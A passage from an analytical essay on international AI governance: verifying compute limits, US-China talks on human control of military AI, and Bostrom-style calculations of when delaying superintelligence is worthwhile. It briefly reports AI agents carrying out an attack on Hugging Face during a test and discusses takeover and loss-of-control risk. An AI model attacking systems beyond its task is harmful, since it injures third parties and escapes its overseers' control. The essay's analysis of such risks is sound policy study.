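| Interview researchers | Who the best people are and what they work on | UN inspectors questioned Iraqi weapons scientists, but nobody does this for AI |
| Use intelligence services | Little, unless a government reveals how it found something | Yes |

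Existing methods are better at finding large sites than at checking what happens inside them. If an agreement began today, governments could count chips and visit each other's sites, but they could not yet reliably confirm that a working data centre was following the rules.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026 without agreeing to any limits on training or any inspections. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the September meeting at the White House. The US government announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The Chinese government mentioned continuing dialogue and joint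 work against misuse, and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

War on the Rocks classifies these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps without enforcement or verification that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. Such steps can still be useful, and sometimes come before binding ones. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which limited no weapons, and in August they signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests.

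A government can report through an incident channel only what it knows. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law makes companies report safety incidents to the government, and the White House Accord does not require it either. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing a way to report them, but it is not a regulator. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year, while British developers released one.

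China has more power over its companies, but divides it among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. According to Delo, many of the country's best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's strongest models. Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of those models. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so if the victim had been a Chinese bank, the US government would have had nothing to tell the Chinese government during that time.

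The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In a broader version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

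The understanding extends a 2024 agreement that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and could make an accidental war less likely. But it doesn't cover training more capable models, and compliance would be very hard to check. According to the Oxford report, detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. Data centres are easier to check because they stay in one place and use a lot of power, whereas a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for an order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

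### What each side says it wants

The US government wants AI safeguards that still let it stay ahead. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to be careful". According to VOA, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and rules that would stifle the technology. Bessent favours more openness between the US and China, but thinks the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers are using. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

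China's government says it wants AI to stay under human control and countries to work together to govern it. In 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Its internet regulator recently called for safety testing and for safeguards against loss of control. But China's latest five-year plan also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit computing power was another way to hold China back, and American officials could reasonably suspect that China would sign a treaty to catch up.

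These positions leave room for governments to exchange information about incidents and perhaps to test inspection equipment together. They leave much less room for the MIRI draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. Their staged version would start with transparency and build up to limits.

American law is another obstacle. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI told Shapira that a treaty has no realistic chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, which takes two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make agreements without ratification, but the next president can cancel them. Obama made the Iran nuclear deal this way in 2015, and Trump abandoned it three years later. China would have to decide whether to open its data centres to inspection in return for an agreement that could be cancelled so easily.

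*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with American regulation. *AI 2040*, an earlier plan from the same group, the AI Futures Project, put international coordination first. The group now argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. This should hold while Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would fade as they caught up. Domestic rules would also let the US practise monitoring its own data centres before it asked China to accept the same.

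### What other governments can contribute

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, but the briefing created no obligations. *Look to the Skies* reports that almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly that month mentioned AI. Governments made several proposals, none of which sets a limit on training. Britain proposed global principles, Türkiye a UN convention, and Germany and Singapore mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries backed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for human control and raised the question of whether the world needs a new AI institution.

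*Look to the Skies* recommends aviation as a model, because the UN's aviation agency has combined common safety rules with rapid growth. But airlines need permission to land in other countries, so those countries can turn away unsafe aircraft. That advantage would be hard to copy for AI, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model without sending anything abroad.

Other countries could still have some influence by controlling access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU's members and others should admit only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. They want these countries to agree on common demands before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Companies that want to sell to more than a billion people would have good reason to comply, but the rule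 would not cover models they kept for their own research.

Some of these countries could do more by controlling the supply of chips. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory. In December 2025 the US and several allies, including Japan and South Korea, signed the Pax Silica declaration, which aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. The declaration doesn't limit AI training, and China is likely to see it as an attempt to exclude it. But the governments involved could agree to record where new chips go, and that register would be useful if Washington and Beijing later decided to negotiate.

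## What delay would buy and what it would cost

Governments have little reason to let rivals inspect their data centres unless the time they gain is worth the trouble. Most proposals for steering AI assume that a good outcome requires trustworthy systems, power that stays answerable to the public, gains that reach most people, and choices that can be revised later. Solving alignment would provide only the first, because a president or a company could use a perfectly obedient system against everybody else.

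Time spent making systems trustworthy would mostly go into alignment research, monitoring and security. Some of this work can start with existing models. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Other work needs stronger AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the AGI itself instead of a weaker system, and have it help them. He assumes in his model that progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much slower after that, though nobody has measured these periods.

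Keeping power accountable depends much less on better models. Legislators have to decide who may give orders to powerful AI systems, and courts and auditors have to learn to check them. Governments could also design a tax on AI companies now, though they would know more about whom to help once job losses had begun. Felipe Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that political leverage for such measures may be greatest just as AI starts to displace workers. Keeping decisions open to change would require institutions to have staff who can still do the work without AI, and emergency powers to expire unless legislators renew them.

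*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that only alignment needs work in advance. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, other preparations are wasted, and if it is aligned, people can use it to solve the remaining problems. This is reasonable for a task like redesigning pensions, where superintelligence would help and people could correct early mistakes. It is much less convincing for the distribution of power. Whoever controlled the first aligned superintelligence would choose which problems it worked on, so the rules about who controls it have to exist beforehand.

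### The costs of waiting

Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths every day, most of which superintelligence might prevent. Fist and Khan add abundant robotic labour to the benefits that a slowdown could postpone. Rodriguez replies that nobody is close to making full use of current models, which could still transform medicine and the economy. During a slowdown, developers could also keep improving narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Carlsmith suspects that narrow tools would deliver less than their advocates hope, in which case a slowdown would still delay some of the benefits.

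People often overlook the harm from delay because nobody can name the victims. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses this case to show that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The case also shows that they can tolerate the consequences for decades.

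A second drawback of delay is the power that enforcement gives to the people in charge of it. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that anyone who controlled the world's computing power would be dangerously powerful, and that many arguments for delay overlook this and count only the lost time. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, with less public oversight. Carlsmith thinks the problem is manageable within one country. The American aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft without building aircraft, and an AI regulator could likewise stop a training run without owning a model. There is no neutral body to do this between countries, so he worries most about plans in which one government or coalition enforces the limits through military superiority.

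Enforcing a slowdown could concentrate power, though expiry dates and several independent overseers would reduce that danger. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, in whichever company or state got ahead. But a long slowdown would need more intrusive enforcement than a short one.

Careful developers might also lose ground to careless ones. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Trump rejects a slowdown because it would let China catch up. How fast that could happen depends on how quickly research reduces the compute needed for a given model. If that compute halves every eight months, four halvings would cancel America's 16-fold advantage in computing power in 32 months. If it falls tenfold a year, the advantage would last about 14 months. Theft or a growing supply of Chinese chips would shorten these periods, and slower Chinese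 research would lengthen them. The lead might therefore allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but not a decade.

Amodei would protect the lead with chip restrictions and better defences against theft. These measures make a unilateral slowdown safer but an agreement harder to reach. TechRadar reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the laboratories' warnings "fearmongering". Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down might help an authoritarian state gain lasting dominance. An agreement that froze every country in its current position would avoid this, but the countries that are behind would have to sign it.

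A pause could also end in a sudden jump, because chips and methods that developers were not allowed to use would pile up in the meantime, creating what researchers call an overhang. Suppose that each year the largest affordable training run doubles and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three. After a two-year ban on larger runs, the first new run would be effectively 2² × 3² = 36 times as large as the last one. Without the ban, developers would have reached the same point through several intermediate models, and people could have learned from each. Calero expects that progress would not fully catch up after a pause, though it would come somewhat close, but notes that a short pause could leave less time for safety work if the rebound came just as models were becoming dangerous.

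*We're not ready* warned that campaigns for a pause might produce this sort of half-measure, a temporary ban on large runs that didn't restrict algorithms or chip production. A slowly rising limit would release some of the pressure. Calero thinks that if a slowdown lasted about five years, weaker demand for chips might also slow their improvement, but he is not confident because that depends on how the industry would respond.

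A badly timed pause could use up public support. Bostrom points out that if governments stopped AI too early and nothing seemed to come of it, they would be less willing to stop it again when it mattered. He also fears that a brief moratorium could become permanent because there would always be a reason to wait a little longer. Preparing to slow down uses up less support than slowing down. The laboratory employees who signed July's letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked only for the tools to gain time later.

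### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to weigh these costs against the risk. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and first assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect to live longer with it whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

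The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Very few people propose never, so the more useful question is whether to wait another year. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Assume that superintelligence would end these deaths. Let *p* be the risk of universal death from launching now, and *q* the risk from launching in a year. A person alive today reaches the new era with probability 1 − *p* if developers launch now, and 0.9927 × (1 − *q*) if they wait. Waiting is better when

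*p* − *q* > 0.0073 × (1 − *q*).

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, or by somewhat less if the remaining risk is high. If the risk is 10%, for example, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to 9%, but not if it cut it only to 9.5%.

Bostrom sets a higher bar because he uses a death rate of 2.5% a year (1/40), which Carlsmith thinks is much too high. The two figures differ because people do not die at a constant rate. Most people alive today are fairly young, so few will die next year and many more in 40 years. The lower rate suits a delay of a few years better, but it is too low for delays of several decades.

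Bostrom also derives the best length of delay. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, *p* the initial risk, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table applies this formula with both death rates.

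| Initial risk of universal death | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.73% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 5.1 years |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 90% | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

The 20-year figure is too long, because people alive now would be older by then and dying at a higher rate. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. A short delay is enough if the risk falls very quickly, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting mostly means that more people die before launch. With Bostrom's death rate and a 50% risk that shrank by only 1% of its value each year, the best choice would be to launch immediately.

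The answer also depends on how large the benefit is. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life of 40 years, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 33%. A smaller reduction in risk would also justify waiting a year. Someone who died during the delay would miss 20 extra years, whereas the average person would lose 60 if everyone died, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.24 percentage points.

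Including future generations changes the calculation more. If they count equally and there could be very many of them, the deaths of people alive now make little difference to the total. The main drawback of delay is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation before superintelligence can help prevent it. Carlsmith puts that chance at roughly 0.1% a year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes more generally that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers.

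However, the other dangers may grow during a delay. If existing AI made pandemics so much easier to engineer that the yearly risk from these dangers rose to 1%, it would be worth accepting more AI risk than if only people alive today counted. Even counting future people does not justify waiting until AI is almost certainly safe. Suppose other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance each year and safety work removes 3% of the remaining AI risk each year. Once the AI risk falls to about 3%, another year of work removes less than 0.1 percentage points, so waiting adds more risk than it removes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish developers who care about their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

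Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also lengthens it. Giving priority to people who are old, ill or poor shortens it, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. People do not always want what this reasoning predicts. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent.

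In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. In another reply to the paper's critics, he observed that real governments take an even narrower view, because they care little about people in other countries. That describes politics accurately, but it is a weak reason to leave out everyone who might live later.

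The calculation also measures success mainly in years of healthy life. A takeover that left everybody alive and comfortable would barely count as a loss, even though people would no longer govern themselves. Someone who values self-government should count the risk of losing it as well as the risk of death, which makes waiting more attractive as long as waiting reduces both.

### Now, later or indefinitely

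Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months, or perhaps a few years, before releasing it widely. He argues that safety research would achieve most during that pause. The plan only works if a laboratory can hold the finished system safely and its rivals wait or fall behind. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before the main model involved was released.

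Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, would probably slow development now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough for developers to slow down later. He told Patel that these practices are probably not mature enough for developers to notice when things start going wrong. He and Bostrom both want extra time at the later stage, but Christiano doubts that anyone will be able to take it without preparation.

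As an invented example, suppose a pause just before release would halve a 20% risk of catastrophe, but laboratories have only a 40% chance of managing such a pause. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. If a year spent on security and inspection raised their chance to 80%, the overall risk would fall to 12%. That four-point reduction would justify the year's delay even at Bostrom's death rate.

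Calero worries that early pauses waste time. He thinks restrictions should slow AI most during what he calls critical windows, when models are not yet dangerous but are close enough that researchers can study the danger. A six-month pause before such a window would only postpone it. He proposes a yearly cap on the computing power each company may use for research and development, with a rising tax on use below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs. Companies could earn a larger allowance by presenting an approved safety case. The research cap matters because, by one estimate for one laboratory, final training runs use only about a tenth as much computing power as research. However, a dishonest company might label its research as customer use, and a cap that held back only the leaders would let others catch up.

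Calero's argument is strongest for alignment research, which benefits from stronger models. It is weaker for the security work Christiano wants, because guarding a file or vetting staff doesn't require studying a better model. Calero also accepts that a complete pause could be right in some conditions, such as when harm would arrive suddenly or when there are no good warning signs. The second condition may already be close to true, given how hard GPT-6 Astra is to test and monitor. If so, waiting for the critical window would risk recognising it too late. But a pause on algorithms alone would let unused chips accumulate, so Christiano's plan would also need a gradual restart.

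Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after biologists have produced people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take well over a decade, because researchers would first have to develop the enhancements and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work. He would rather use the time to have AI do most of the alignment research, if developers can make that AI safe.

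Whether a 20-year ban would be worthwhile depends on the initial risk from AI and on whether future generations count. At least 14% of the people alive now would die during those 20 years. If only people alive now count, the ban could never be worthwhile at an initial risk of 5%, but it easily could be for someone who shares Soares's estimate of 77%. If future generations also count and other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance each year, waiting 20 years would add only about two percentage points of risk, so even a 5% risk from AI might justify the ban if the extra time removed most of that risk. This all assumes that governments could enforce the ban for 20 years, which Carlsmith doubts.

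Carlsmith would rather have developers meet a safety standard before each new level of capability than take a single long pause. Regulators could adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. He thinks a well-coordinated world would spend at least a few years on this process, and possibly many more. He warns against requiring formal proof or near-unanimous agreement before development resumes, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Under his rule, regulators should lift a restriction when another year of it would remove less risk than it added, even if some risk from AI remained.
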